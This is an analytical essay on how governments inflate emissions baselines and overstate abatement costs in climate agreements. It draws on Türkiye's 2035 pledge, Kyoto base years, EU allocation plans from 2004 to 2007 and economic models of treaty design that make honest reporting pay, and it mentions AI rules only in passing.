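# Inflated emissions baselines and misreported abatement costs in climate burden-sharing, and their lessons for AI obligations

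## How a country's own figures set its share of the effort

Burden-sharing divides a common effort among the parties who have agreed to it. In climate policy, the effort is reducing greenhouse gas emissions, and the parties are mostly states. Each country's share usually depends on how much it emitted in some past year, how much it would emit in future if it did nothing more, and what it would cost to emit less. Governments know these figures better than outsiders do, and they supply them in most climate agreements. A government that reports high expected emissions or high costs can therefore end up with less to do. Some rules for artificial intelligence similarly depend on what developers or states declare about their own systems, but climate policy has the longer record.

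Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party writes its own climate pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution (NDC). In November 2025 the Republic of Türkiye (2025), in *The Second Nationally Determined Contribution (NDC 3.0)*, pledged to keep its 2035 emissions 466 million tonnes (Mt) below "business as usual", at no more than 643 Mt. These figures add up to a business-as-usual level of 1,109 Mt, more than twice the 483 Mt that Türkiye emitted in 2023. The pledge is a 42% cut from the business-as-usual level, but it allows emissions to rise 31% to 33% from 2023, depending on the data set, according to the Center for Global Sustainability's *2035 NDC Assessment* (2026).

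The government did not explain in the pledge how it calculated its business-as-usual level, and in a footnote it deferred the method and sectoral projections to a later report. In *2035 NDC Target* (2026), Climate Action Tracker, a group that rates national pledges, compared the target with its own projection of Turkish emissions under policies already in force. Excluding land use and forests, the target is 694 Mt and the projection is 551–641 Mt. If that projection is right, Türkiye can meet its pledge without adopting any new policies. However, in *Türkiye Submits Its Second Nationally Determined Contribution to the United Nations* (2025), Türkiye's Directorate of Climate Change called the target the highest possible level of mitigation and reported that the country had developed its own model of every sector in its emissions inventory. The high number could come from an optimistic growth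 forecast, a scenario that leaves out policies of recent years, or a wish for an easy target, but the pledge does not include enough detail to tell which.

### Baselines, abatement and allowances

A business-as-usual (BAU) projection is an estimate of what emissions would be without the policy or pledge in question. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines the term more narrowly in its *Annex I* glossary (2022), as assuming no policies beyond those now in place and economic development in line with recent trends. A country that already subsidises wind power can include the subsidy's effect in its BAU projection or leave it out, and leaving it out makes the projection higher. In its earlier glossary, the IPCC (2014) described baseline scenarios as counterfactual constructions and warned against reading them as predictions.

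A baseline is the level of emissions from which a target or an allocation is calculated. It can be a projection, but Clapp and Prag (2012), in *Projecting Emissions Baselines for National Climate Policy*, a paper for the OECD, list a single past year (a base year) and a simple historical trend as alternatives. They add that even a projected baseline may deliberately differ from business as usual (BAU). The baseline is a number written into a rule, while BAU can only be estimated, because it never happens if the policy works.

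Abatement is a country's business-as-usual (BAU) emissions minus its actual emissions. A country that would have emitted 100 Mt and emits 80 Mt has abated 20 Mt, even if it emitted only 70 Mt the year before. The abatement cost is the cost of avoiding those 20 Mt. The marginal abatement cost is the cost of avoiding one more tonne, which normally rises as the cheap options run out.

In an emissions trading system, the authorities set a cap on the total number of allowances for a period, each covering one tonne of emissions. *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), which created the EU Emissions Trading System, requires the operator of a power station or steelworks to hand in enough allowances every April to match the plant's verified emissions from the year before. Operators buy more allowances if they have too few and can sell any they don't need.

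### Three routes from a reported figure to a burden

**A projection sets an allocation.** When the EU's emissions trading system started in 2005, each member state proposed its own cap in a national allocation plan and divided it among its installations. The European Union's *Criteria for National Allocation Plans* (2003) tied the total to the state's Kyoto target and to "actual and projected progress" towards it, and barred states from allocating more than was "likely to be needed". Both tests rely partly on forecasts, and the European Commission (2004), the EU's executive, called the criteria containing them central pillars of a plan's design. States had to give away at least 95% of the allowances, so a higher projection could mean more free allowances, each with a market price. The Commission had three months to reject a plan, but the first year of trading still closed with a surplus of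 allowances.

**A country's emissions target can be calculated from a base year or a projected baseline.** Under the Kyoto Protocol (United Nations, 1997), a country's limit for 2008–2012 (its "assigned amount") is a fixed percentage of its base-year emissions, multiplied by five. A country with a percentage of 92 and base-year emissions of 100 Mt may emit 460 Mt over the five years. If its statisticians put base-year emissions at 105 Mt instead, it may emit 483 Mt, so each extra tonne in the base year allows 4.6 more tonnes over the period. The base year was normally 1990, but countries moving from a planned to a market economy could use another, and any country with a target could choose 1995 for three groups of industrial gases. Many Paris pledges, like Türkiye's, start from a projected baseline instead.

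**Governments can cite high costs to seek a lighter target or a transfer.** The EU criteria also required allocations to match each activity's potential to reduce emissions, and allowed states to consider competition from outside the Union. A government could thus argue that its steelworks had no affordable way to cut emissions. Under the Paris Agreement, cost figures more often accompany a request for money. The *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), from the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), covers 64 new pledges. The financial needs that governments costed in them total about $1.97 trillion, of which $1.339 trillion is for cutting emissions. Türkiye's pledge estimates that reaching net zero by 2053 will require extra investment of at least 1.7% of GDP a year, and says international finance will be essential for its 2035 target. Because such figures can support requests for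 money, it is worth examining how governments produce them. The requests are not evidence that the figures are too high, and many poorer countries do face large costs.

### The arithmetic of a high baseline

Suppose a country pledges to emit a fraction r less than a baseline R that it reports itself. It may then emit (1 − r)R. Let B be its true BAU emissions, the amount it would emit without the pledge. The abatement the pledge requires is the difference:

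required abatement = B − (1 − r)R

With B = 100 and a pledged cut of 20%, the outcome depends on R as follows.

| Reported baseline R | Emissions allowed | Cut announced | Abatement required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 110 | 88 | 22 | 12 |
| 125 | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| 140 | 112 | 28 | none; surplus of 12 |

The more a country overestimates its baseline, the larger its announced cut and the smaller its required one. The announced cut, rR, exceeds the required abatement by R − B, so each tonne of overestimate adds a tonne of announced abatement that the country doesn't have to make.

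The pledge stops binding when (1 − r)R equals B, that is, when R/B reaches 1/(1 − r). This break-even ratio is 1.11 for a 10% pledge, 1.25 for a 20% pledge and 2 for a 50% pledge. The shallower the pledge, the larger the share of it that an inflated baseline cancels. A baseline 10% too high cancels nine-tenths of a 10% pledge, two-fifths of a 20% pledge and a tenth of a 50% pledge. Ordinary forecasts can easily miss by 10% over a decade, so a shallow pledge against a projection may require almost nothing even when everyone involved is honest.

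Türkiye's 42% pledge gives a break-even of about 1.72, which means the pledge requires abatement only if true BAU in 2035 is above 643 Mt. Climate Action Tracker's projection falls below the target on its own accounting basis, which suggests hot air, the surplus that arises when a target lies above BAU emissions. But a projection under current policies already includes the savings from measures that Türkiye adopted earlier. If the government's BAU leaves those measures out, part of the gap is real abatement, though not a result of the new pledge.

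Türkiye's 2030 target shows why the percentage cut alone is a poor measure of effort. According to Climate Action Tracker's country page, *Türkiye*, the government raised its pledged cut from 21% to 41% in 2023 but kept the 2030 BAU figure of 1,175 Mt that it had filed in 2015. The change lowered the permitted level by 235 Mt, but the group still expects Türkiye to overachieve the target comfortably under current policies. The government's newer BAU figure for 2035 is also lower than its old figure for 2030. Either the government now thinks the old projection was too high, or the new one includes policies that the old one did not.

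A government that only wants an easy target needs a baseline no higher than the break-even, but one that can sell its surplus or save it for later benefits from every further tonne. Under Kyoto, a country could transfer part of its assigned amount to another country and could ask to carry an unused part into the next period. In the EU system, the surplus belonged to companies, which could sell it at once.

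The same formula works for a base year if past emissions replace R. Hot air can then appear even when every reported figure is correct, because B may fall well below the base-year level for reasons unrelated to climate policy.

### How far and how soon anyone can check

Past emissions are the easiest to check, because inspectors can compare an inventory with fuel statistics and the calculation follows agreed methods. Kyoto required each country with a target to run a national system for estimating emissions, and provided for adjustments where a country departed from the accepted methods. In the EU system, verifiers check each installation's report every year. But reported past emissions can still change when the accepted method changes. Herold (2018), in *Accounting for baseline targets*, gives the example of Argentina, where switching from the 1996 to the 2006 IPCC guidelines lowered reported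 total emissions by 7% and agricultural emissions by 26%, without any cheating. If a country computes its baseline with one method and its later emissions with the other, it can show a reduction that never took place.

No one can verify a projection of future emissions on the day a government files it, though reviewers can examine the inputs if the government publishes them. Years later, reviewers can see actual emissions but not what they would have been under business as usual (BAU), because the policy has affected emissions. If emissions are below the projection, the policy may have worked, the projection may have been inflated, or both. The IPCC (2014) glossary likewise says that additionality, or whether a project or policy goes beyond BAU, is hard to establish because the baseline is counterfactual. A government may also revise its projection. The OECD working paper *Accounting for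 baseline targets in NDCs* examines the effects of updating a baseline target to reflect new assumptions or better methods.

Abatement costs are even harder to check. An auditor can count what a company spent on a new furnace, but the abatement cost is the extra spending divided by the emissions avoided, and both depend on what the company would have done otherwise. If a country wins a lighter target by claiming high costs, it may never make the cuts, which would leave no actual spending to compare with the claim. The market price of allowances gives some outside evidence of marginal cost, at least while allowances are scarce.

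### Lies, favourable assumptions and errors

A ministry that expects emissions of 100 and reports 125 is lying. Suppose instead that its economists consider growth of 2% to 5% plausible and 3% most likely, but enter 5% in the model. Each input is defensible, but the result is higher than the ministry's own best estimate. If the ministry knows this, it has inflated its baseline too, though a critic would struggle to find a false number. By contrast, a ministry makes an honest error when it reports its best estimate and that estimate turns out to be wrong.

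All three have the same effect in the formula, and outsiders can find them very hard to tell apart. Honest projections vary widely, so a strategically chosen number can go unnoticed. Clapp and Prag cite baselines for Mexico, produced by several institutions with different models, that varied by more than 60% for 2020 and more than 80% for 2030, partly because they did not all cover the same gases. They found no standard international guidance for setting national baselines. Six years later, Herold still found no IPCC method for projections, and noted that assumptions such as GDP growth have political implications and are not neutral.

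Erickson and Broekhoff (2017), in *Baselines for assessing urban GHG abatement need to be transparent*, found both a favourable assumption and an apparent mistake in a study by C40 Cities. C40, a network of city governments, had estimated how much the world's cities could abate by 2050. It chose to assume that energy would get no cleaner unless city governments acted, although the International Energy Agency and others expected improvement from national policies alone. Erickson and Broekhoff accept that a "worst case" baseline can have legitimate uses. C40 also appears to have used GDP forecasts without correcting them for inflation of a little over 2% a year, an error that by itself doubled projected urban emissions in 2050. The error seems unlikely to have been deliberate, but it made the cities' potential contribution look bigger, and people presumably search less hard for mistakes that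 favour them. If C40 had published its GDP and energy forecasts, outsiders might have caught the error sooner.

### Kyoto, the EU trading system and Paris

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, and it entered into force in February 2005. Only industrialised countries took on emissions limits, which covered 2008–2012 and aimed to bring their combined emissions at least 5% below 1990 levels. The EU's members at the time accepted a joint cut of 8% and divided it among themselves. The European Commission (2001) proposed to express the national shares in tonnes only once definitive base-year figures existed, by the end of 2007 at the latest.

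The EU adopted its emissions trading directive in October 2003 and asked states for their first allocation plans by the end of March 2004. The first trading period ran from 2005 to 2007, and the second ran from 2008 to 2012, the same years as the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period. Allowances were valid only for the period in which they were issued. Under the directive, states could choose whether to replace unused first-period allowances with second-period ones, but they had to replace allowances left over from the second period. In April 2009 a new directive deleted the *Criteria for National Allocation Plans*, and from 2013 a single EU-wide cap replaced the national ones.

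The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended pledges to almost every country and let each country decide what to pledge. Each party must submit a new nationally determined contribution (NDC) every five years. *The new NDCs for 2035*, by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, reports that 104 of the 180 parties with an active pledge had filed a 2035 target by the end of March 2026. No outside body can reject an NDC, whereas the European Commission could reject an allocation plan.

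## Why a country gains by overstating its costs, and what a treaty can do about it

A treaty that requires larger cuts from countries that can make them cheaply has a lower total cost than one that requires the same cuts from every country. But such a treaty relies on cost figures that governments can overstate, and a country that gets a lighter target still benefits from other countries' cuts. A small model shows how strong the incentive to overstate costs is, and economists have used more elaborate versions to work out which treaties can withstand it.

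### The temptation in numbers

Suppose that each unit of abatement, wherever it takes place, is worth b to each of n countries. A country that abates an amount a pays c·a²/2, so its marginal abatement cost is c·a. Its payoff is:

payoff = b × (total abatement of all countries) − c·a²/2

A country acting alone abates until one more unit would cost it more than it gains, which happens at c·a = b, so it abates b/c. But each unit also benefits the other n − 1 countries, so a treaty that maximises the sum of all payoffs has each country abate until c·a = nb, or a = nb/c. This efficient treaty requires every country to abate n times as much as it would alone, and requires more from countries with a low c.

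Take two countries with b = 1 and c = 1. Without a treaty, each abates 1 and has a net benefit of 1.5. Under the efficient treaty, each abates 2, receives a benefit of 4 and bears a cost of 2, for a net benefit of 2. Now suppose one country falsely reports c = 2 and the treaty bases its target on that report. Its target drops to 1 and its actual cost falls from 2 to 0.5, while total abatement falls only from 4 to 3. Its net benefit rises to 2.5, while the honest country's falls to 1, less than the 1.5 it would have had without a treaty.

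| Cost reported (true cost 1) | Liar's abatement | Liar's payoff | Honest country's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 1.82 | 2.17 | 1.82 | 3.98 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 2.44 | 1.33 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.38 | 0.5 | 2.88 |

A country gains most by reporting n times its true cost. The treaty then assigns it nb/(nc), or b/c, which is what it would choose alone, while the other countries still abate at the treaty level. If it reports 4, it gives up abatement whose benefit to itself exceeds its true cost. If both countries report 2, each abates 1 and gets 1.5, the same as without a treaty.

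Even a small overstatement benefits the country that makes it. A country that overstates its cost by 10% gains about 0.17, while the sum of payoffs falls by less than 0.02, because nearly all of the gain comes at the other country's expense. The largest possible gain from lying is (n − 1)²b²/2c, which grows with the number of countries. In a treaty among ten countries with the same b and c, each gets 50 if all report honestly, but a country that reports ten times its true cost gets 90.5. Perhaps nobody would believe a tenfold cost, but a country that only doubles its figure still gets 82.5, so it makes four-fifths of the possible gain.

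The analysis so far assumes that countries carry out the abatement the treaty assigns, that the treaty involves no payments, and that nobody can check a cost claim. The simplest remedy is to ignore the cost claims, which requires no change to these assumptions. Each of the other remedies below relaxes at least one of them.

### The same target for everyone

Suppose there are four countries, again with b = 1. Each has a cost of either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and only its own government knows which. With full knowledge, a treaty would assign an abatement of 4 to low-cost countries and 2 to high-cost ones, for an average payoff of 6. If the treaty instead relies on reported costs, every country reports a cost of 2, so everyone abates 2 and the average payoff is 5. The drafters could do better by ignoring the reports and setting a single target of 2.67 for every country, based on the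 average cost of 1.5. The average payoff would then be 5.33, still 11% below the full-knowledge payoff because no one can verify the countries' claims.

If a treaty offered a strict target and a lenient one, both low-cost and high-cost countries would choose the lenient one. Without a treaty, a low-cost country would abate 1 and a high-cost country 0.5, and any worthwhile target is well above both figures. Some countries would choose the strict target only if costs varied much more widely.

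Harrison and Lagunoff (2013), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design for a Global Commons*, proved a result of this kind in a richer setting. (Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set good rules when participants know things the rule-maker doesn't.) In their model, countries draw on a shared stock of carbon over infinitely many periods. Each country values both using the carbon and leaving it in the ground, and only that country observes the weight θ it places on use. An international agency recommends quotas but can't enforce them. If θ were public, each country's quota would be proportional to its own θ. Because θ is private, the best achievable quota is instead proportional to the average θ one would expect of such a country, whatever it reports. Two countries that look alike at the start therefore get the same quota permanently, even if their needs later diverge. The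 proof requires that countries be patient and that the highest possible θ be less than n times the lowest.

The agency can set different quotas for Luxembourg and India, based on any differences that everyone could see at the outset. It has to ignore only what countries say about themselves afterwards. Harrison and Lagunoff still call the implications troubling, because countries whose needs grow faster than expected get too little. They give India, Brazil and China as examples, and say these countries would in effect subsidise the United States, Japan and the EU.

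In the published version, Harrison and Lagunoff (2017) add that the result holds even when private information is negligible, but in that case the loss is small. If the four countries above had costs of 1 or 1.1, a single target would still be the best available, and it would lose only about 0.2% of the full-information payoff. The loss from uniform quotas is large when countries differ a lot in ways that outsiders cannot see.

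### Penalties without inspections, and with them

*Designing the Optimal International Climate Agreement with Variability in Commitments* (McAllister and Schnakenberg, 2021) examines whether a treaty with strong enough sanctions could do better. It uses a one-off version of Harrison and Lagunoff's model and adds a penalty K for staying outside the treaty, which could be a loss of trade privileges, alliances or prestige. Everyone can observe emissions, but only the country itself knows its θ, and the treaty cannot move money between members.

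Without investigations, the best treaty that every country will join sets one quota for all, no matter how large K, the penalty for leaving, is. The penalty applies only to countries that leave, and a country that lies about its costs and then meets its lenient quota hasn't left. K affects only how strict the single quota can be. When K is near zero, the quota is as lax as the least willing country demands. When K is very large, the quota tightens to the average of what the treaty would assign if every country's true costs were known.

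A weak penalty also means choosing between a treaty with many members and one with strict limits. McAllister and Schnakenberg's online supplement gives an example with three countries, a total carbon stock of 2 and no penalty. Two countries care mostly about conservation and the third mostly about emitting. A treaty that all three will sign has to let each emit 0.62, or 1.85 in total. A treaty between the two willing countries can limit them to 0.29 each. The third then emits 1.14, but total emissions are only 1.71 and the sum of payoffs is higher. The countries differ more than the uniform-quota proof allows, so the example illustrates the trade-off but not the proof. Bourany (2024) finds a similar trade-off for climate clubs that use a carbon tax and tariffs, where admitting more countries means lowering the tax.

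The picture changes once someone can investigate. Suppose that the treaty body can check a cost report with probability p, and that it expels a country caught lying, which then pays K but is free to abate as little as it likes. In the two-country example, a liar gets 2.5 if nobody checks and 2.5 − K if somebody does. Honesty brings 2. Lying stops paying when:

p × K ≥ 0.5

The body must check half of all reports when K = 1, one in ten when K = 5, and one in a hundred when K = 50. McAllister and Schnakenberg prove more generally that for any investigative budget above zero, some penalty is large enough to make the fully efficient treaty possible, with a different quota for each country. The treaty is then incentive-compatible, meaning that each country does best by reporting truthfully. It can also be broad and deep, because keeping the most reluctant country in no longer requires relaxing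 everyone's quota.

More checking makes up for a weak penalty only to a point. In the example, a K below 0.5 fails even if the body checks every report, because a country would rather leave openly than abate 2. Very large and very rare penalties rest on the model's strong assumption that a check always reveals the truth. Real investigators will sometimes mistake an honest forecast for a lie, and with K = 50 a single mistake would make an innocent country lose 25 times what it gets from the treaty. Governments would hesitate to impose such a penalty, and countries that expected them to hesitate would take it less seriously. McAllister and Schnakenberg also note that an organisation that depends on a few powerful states may be reluctant to investigate them.

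McAllister and Schnakenberg show that trade can supply the penalty K without a world government. Countries keep barriers low for partners in good standing and raise them permanently against the rest. This threat is credible as long as countries care enough about future trade, and the penalty grows with the number of trading partners and the value of the trade. The theory requires someone to check costs, but reviewers in existing climate institutions mostly check emissions and compliance. The European Commission's review of national allocation plans is one of the few cases in which an outside body examined the claims on which a state's share depended.

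### Paying countries for what they do

Payments between countries can remove the need for cost reports. In the two-country example, suppose each country receives 1 for every unit it abates, which is what that unit is worth to the other country. It now gains 2 from each unit and chooses to abate 2. If its cost were 2, it would choose 1, which is again the efficient amount. Harrison and Lagunoff prove that payments that sum to zero can also restore the efficient outcome in their model. But they doubt that any such scheme is politically feasible. It assumes that every country can afford its payments, and the countries with the greatest need to emit would have to pay those with the least. In future, this will often mean poorer countries paying richer ones.

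There is a further obstacle, which is that no country has to sign. Slechten, in *Environmental agreements under asymmetric information*, studies two countries with the same kind of cost curve as in the example. Payments between them must balance, and if either refuses the treaty, both go back to acting alone. She writes costs in terms of θ = 1/c, so a high θ means cheap abatement, and assumes that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere within a distance γ of its average, θ_M. The efficient treaty is possible only if:

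γ ≤ θ_M / 3

In other words, the efficient treaty can keep every country in only if the highest possible cost is at most twice the lowest. A low-cost country could always pose as a high-cost one, so the treaty must leave it better off by at least what it would gain from pretending. Economists call this reward an information rent, and it comes out of the gains from cooperation. In Slechten's units, with an average θ of 1, the efficient treaty is worth 0.5 per country on average. When γ is one-third, the rents take up an average of 0.17 and leave 0.33 for a country with the highest cost, which is exactly what it would get without a treaty. If costs vary more than that, the rents grow and the highest-cost country leaves the treaty.

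Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2013), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements*, describe the same conflict as two kinds of free-riding: some countries join but do too little, and others don't join. They propose offering every country the same two options. It can pay a modest fixed sum into a common fund and carry on as it would have done anyway, or it can pay a larger sum and receive a subsidy for each unit of effort, equal to the benefit that unit brings to others. Countries with low costs choose the second option because they will earn a large subsidy, while countries with high costs would earn little and so choose the first. Each country's choice roughly reveals its costs, so no one has to make or check a claim about them.

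Suppose that θ is spread evenly between 1 and 2 and that 65% of the benefit of a country's effort stays at home. Their formulas then give a smaller payment of about 0.14, a larger one of 0.52 and a subsidy of 0.35 per unit. The 30% of countries with the highest costs choose to pay the smaller sum and do nothing extra. Average welfare is 0.73, compared with 0.66 without a treaty and 0.75 if everyone's costs were public, so this simple menu achieves about three-quarters of the possible gain. The working paper prints much lower welfare figures, 0.328 for the menu and 0.367 for the best possible treaty. Those must be a mistake, since no country would sign a treaty that left it worse off, and both figures are below what countries would get without one.

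Whether the menu works depends on what happens when a country refuses it. Martimort and Sand-Zantman assume that the whole treaty then collapses, so the country that refuses loses the treaty's benefits. It is hard to believe that dozens of governments would abandon their climate policies because one country stayed away. If they would carry on without it, no voluntary scheme in the model improves on business as usual.

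### Sharing information before the bargaining starts

Environmental treaties often begin with a framework convention that sets no targets but creates bodies to collect information. The 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution in Europe, for example, led to a system for monitoring emissions, and countries negotiated limits later. Slechten asks whether this early stage could also deal with countries' private knowledge of their costs. In her model, each country decides, before learning its own costs, whether to let an international agency investigate and certify them. If both countries agree, their costs become public, so neither can pose as a high-cost country, and the efficient treaty is always possible.

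The two countries agree to certification only when uncertainty about costs is high. A country that accepts certification gives up the information rent it might have collected. When uncertainty is high, a treaty without certification achieves so little that both countries gain by giving up their rents. When uncertainty is more moderate, certifying one country may be enough to make the treaty work, so each would prefer that the other be certified. At least one then refuses, trying to free-ride on the other's certification, even though certification was meant to prevent free-riding.

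A government that already knows its costs are low has more to lose from certification than one that is still unsure, and would presumably be more reluctant to accept it. This is a reason to set up the auditors early, before governments know their own costs.

### A voluntary treaty with very large transfers

*Should We Stop the COPs?* (Bourlès, Laurent-Lucchetti and Rochet, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, estimates how far global emissions could fall without leaving any country worse off than it is now, if money could move freely between countries. (The COPs are the annual UN climate conferences.) Using data for 69 economies, it finds that a uniform carbon price of about $250 a tonne would cut emissions by 35%. It estimates that the current Paris pledges would cut them by only about 10% if countries carried them out in full. Leaving no country worse off would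 require compensation of about $2.5 trillion a year, or 3% of world GDP. Most of it would flow from rich countries with low emissions to emerging economies that depend heavily on carbon.

This treaty solves the problem of participation, but its model has no private information and doesn't require that honest reporting be in each country's interest. The treaty's designer knows how much each country would lose and pays it exactly that amount. With $2.5 trillion at stake, real governments would have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Accurate compensation would leave a country just as well off as before, so any invented loss that was believed would be profit.

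Bourlès and colleagues have a partial safeguard, although they introduce it for a different purpose. They estimate how much each government cares about the climate from the carbon and consumption taxes it levies, not from what it declares. A government would have to change its actual taxes to distort this evidence, so it is harder to manipulate than a cost estimate in a pledge. But the data come from around 2018, when no payment depended on them. A government that expected compensation for its reluctance could keep its carbon tax low until the negotiations ended.

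### How well the assumptions fit real governments

**A country's costs are only partly private information.** Martimort and Sand-Zantman point out that there are many estimates of what it costs different countries to reduce pollution with known technology. Much less is known about political costs, such as the votes a government would lose by closing coal mines. Slechten also includes political costs among the things outsiders find hard to observe, along with how far clean technology has spread through a country's industries. This suggests that a treaty could base targets on technical costs, which other countries can estimate for themselves, and treat claims of political hardship with more suspicion. But such hardship can be real, and a treaty that ignores it may lose members.

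Governments may not know their own costs either. In most of these models, each country knows its c exactly, but a real ministry has a handful of studies that disagree. This uncertainty does little to weaken the incentive to overstate them. In the worked example, the payoff falls in direct proportion to c, so a government that is unsure does best by reporting n times its average estimate. Investigators then have to spot favourable assumptions instead of uncovering a hidden figure.

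Reputation does less to keep cost reports honest than one might hope. In Harrison and Lagunoff's model, countries deal with each other forever, and the fear of retaliation is enough to make them keep to their quotas without an enforcer. It doesn't make them honest, because partners can see what a country emits but never learn whether its costs were as high as it claimed. Repeated dealing can even make matters worse. If the agency used an honest report in the first period to set a tougher quota in the second, countries would foresee this and lie from the start. The agency has to promise not to use what it learns, or avoid learning it. Reputation should work better where the truth eventually comes out, for instance when a sector that claimed high costs makes its cuts cheaply a few years later, though by then it is too late to correct the original target.

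Perhaps the most doubtful assumption in these models is that governments care only about their own country's payoff. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) tests this. A selfish government counts only the climate damage within its borders, so a country with more people should, other things equal, set a higher carbon price. The United States should have some reason to act alone and Sweden almost none. But in 2020, countries with more people did not tend to have higher carbon prices, even after allowing for differences in income and expected damage. The researchers conclude that lax policies may owe more to lobbying, worries about competitiveness or a lack of public support than to free-riding.

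This weakens the case that free-riding explains weak climate policy, but the test covers the prices governments set at home, not what they tell treaty partners. A government under pressure from its steel industry also has a reason to tell other countries that its costs are high. Some concern for other countries reduces the incentive to exaggerate but does not remove it. If a country in the two-country example valued the other's payoff half as much as its own, its best report would be 1.33 instead of 2. Only a government that cared about foreigners as much as its own citizens would have no reason to exaggerate.

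## How national projections became emission allowances in Europe, 2004–2007

In the spring of 2004, EU governments had to estimate how much CO2 some 11,400 power stations and factories would emit over the next three years, and plan allowances to match. They had reasonably good figures for national emissions. *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006), an early study of the new trading system, explains that the system covered only 30% to 70% of each country's total, and that nobody had previously had a reason to collect figures for the covered plants alone. Governments asked companies for their past emissions, added forecasts of growth, and sent the resulting national allocation plans to the European Commission. The Commission had no verified emissions to compare them with until spring 2006, more than a year after trading began.

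### Past emissions, as companies reported them

Companies supplied their figures largely voluntarily and in a hurry. Governments had less than six months between the directive's adoption and the deadline for their plans, and only five met it. Officials could not verify the figures as thoroughly as they would have liked. Companies reportedly cooperated well. Their free allowances would depend on the figures they submitted, which gave them a reason to cooperate but also an incentive to resolve any doubt in favour of higher emissions. A cement works with incomplete fuel records, for example, could assume it had burned the dirtier fuel, and nobody could easily prove otherwise.

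Officials compared the submissions with other information they held and looked for internal inconsistencies. Companies also had reason to object to inflated claims by their competitors. Ellerman and Buchner therefore warn against exaggerating the bias in these data.

Rivalry between companies works best as a check on inflated claims when the government fixes the total number of allowances first, because one company's inflated claim then leaves less for the others. *Designing National Allocation Plans for EU emissions trading* (Betz, Eichhammer and Schleich, 2004) assessed 16 plans and drafts available in early May 2004 and found that most governments fixed the total first, then scaled down the plants' allocations to fit. If the plants' claims add up to 105 Mt and the total is 100 Mt, each plant gets about 95% of its claim. Poland and the Czech Republic instead proposed caps equal to the sum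 of the allocations to individual plants, so an inflated claim raised the cap and took nothing from anyone else in the country.

The choice of base years also affected how many allowances plants received. All 25 governments based allocations to existing plants on past emissions, but the base period ranged from one year to ten, and some countries let plants leave out their lowest year, as Kettner, Köppl and colleagues (2007) report in *Stringency and Distribution in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme*. For example, a plant that emitted 80,000, 100,000 and 120,000 tonnes in three successive years has an average of 100,000 tonnes, or 110,000 if it leaves out the lowest year. Leaving out that year gets it 10% more allowances, even though every figure it reported is correct.

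### Forecasts of growth

Most governments took their forecasts from existing national climate strategies, and most expected emissions to grow. Of the 23 countries that Ellerman and Buchner examined, 16 gave their plants more allowances for 2005 than the plants had emitted in the base period. Betz and colleagues had already found that most of the caps in the draft plans were above recent emissions but below projected ones, so a government could describe its cap as a reduction while allowing emissions to rise. Italy's proposed allowances appeared to exceed even its own projection for 2006. Betz and colleagues saw a high risk of excess allowances wherever governments "negotiated" projections with companies that wanted a high number. They expected no major emission reductions in the first period unless the Commission insisted on significant changes.

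In January 2004, Germany's environment ministry published a draft plan based on an earlier voluntary commitment by industry. After negotiations with the economics ministry, the final plan allowed 15 Mt a year more than the draft. The increase was only about 3% of the German cap, but it equalled about 70% of the 21 Mt surplus that German plants had in 2005.

The UK calculated power stations' allowances directly from a projection of their emissions, as recorded in Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*HC Deb 26 March 2004 vol 419 c1104W*, 2004). The government projected that power stations would emit 147.8 Mt a year. It subtracted 1.8 Mt as their contribution to the national climate target and set aside about 8% of the remainder for new plants. This left 134 million allowances a year for existing power stations.

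Other British industries received allowances in line with their projected emissions, with no deduction for the climate target. According to the National Audit Office's *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme* (2009), the government put the whole burden on power companies because they faced little foreign competition and could cut emissions cheaply by switching from coal to gas.

Governments also had reasons to accept high forecasts. A generous plan protected domestic industry from a cost that competitors in neighbouring countries might not face. But the Kyoto targets covered the whole economy, so a country struggling to meet its target would have to offset a generous industrial cap by cutting emissions further in transport and housing or by buying emission rights abroad. Eight governments planned to buy 500 to 600 million tonnes' worth with public money, according to the European Commission's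 *Further guidance on allocation plans for the 2008 to 2012 trading period* (2005). Betz and colleagues concluded that many states were treating industry generously at the expense of other sectors and the taxpayer.

Power companies could profit even from a fairly strict allocation. A generator that burns coal uses allowances it could have sold, so in a competitive market it adds their value to the price of electricity, whether or not it paid for them. *Environmental effectiveness and economic efficiency of the European Union Emissions Trading Scheme* (Matthes, Graichen and Repenning, 2005), a report for the environmental group WWF, found that carbon costs were already affecting electricity prices in Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. German power plants had received free allowances for 92.6% of their base-period emissions, and British ones for 72%.

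### What the Commission could check

The Commission tied the "likely to be needed" limit on each cap to the projected emissions of the plants in the system. Betz and colleagues objected that this undermined the Kyoto test, because it let governments justify a cap with a forecast instead of recent emissions.

The Kyoto test imposed no real limit on much of eastern Europe. Poland emitted about 384 Mt of greenhouse gases in 2003, and its Kyoto target allowed 531 Mt a year. Lithuania emitted 17 Mt and could emit 46 Mt. In these cases, the test gave the Commission little basis for objecting, so it could mainly dispute the forecast. Spain, by contrast, emitted 402 Mt and had a target of 329 Mt, but a government in that position could promise to close the gap with purchases abroad or cuts outside the trading system. The Commission lowered some caps because governments could not show that they would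 make the purchases.

The review took about 15 months and ended on 20 June 2005, almost six months into the trading period. The Commission had demanded cuts in 14 of the 25 plans, according to its closing announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Emissions trading European Commission approves last allocation plan ending NAP*. These cuts removed more than 290 million allowances over three years, about 4% of what governments had proposed, leaving a total of about 6.57 billion.

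Poland and Italy accounted for more than 70% of the total reduction. The European Commission (2005) cut Poland's plan by 141.3 million allowances, or 16.5%. Italy agreed to give up 23 million a year, or 9%, according to European Sources Online. The Czech Republic lowered its planned allocation from 323.6 million to 292.8 million allowances before the Commission approved its plan, as Hopkins reported for the environmental news site edie.

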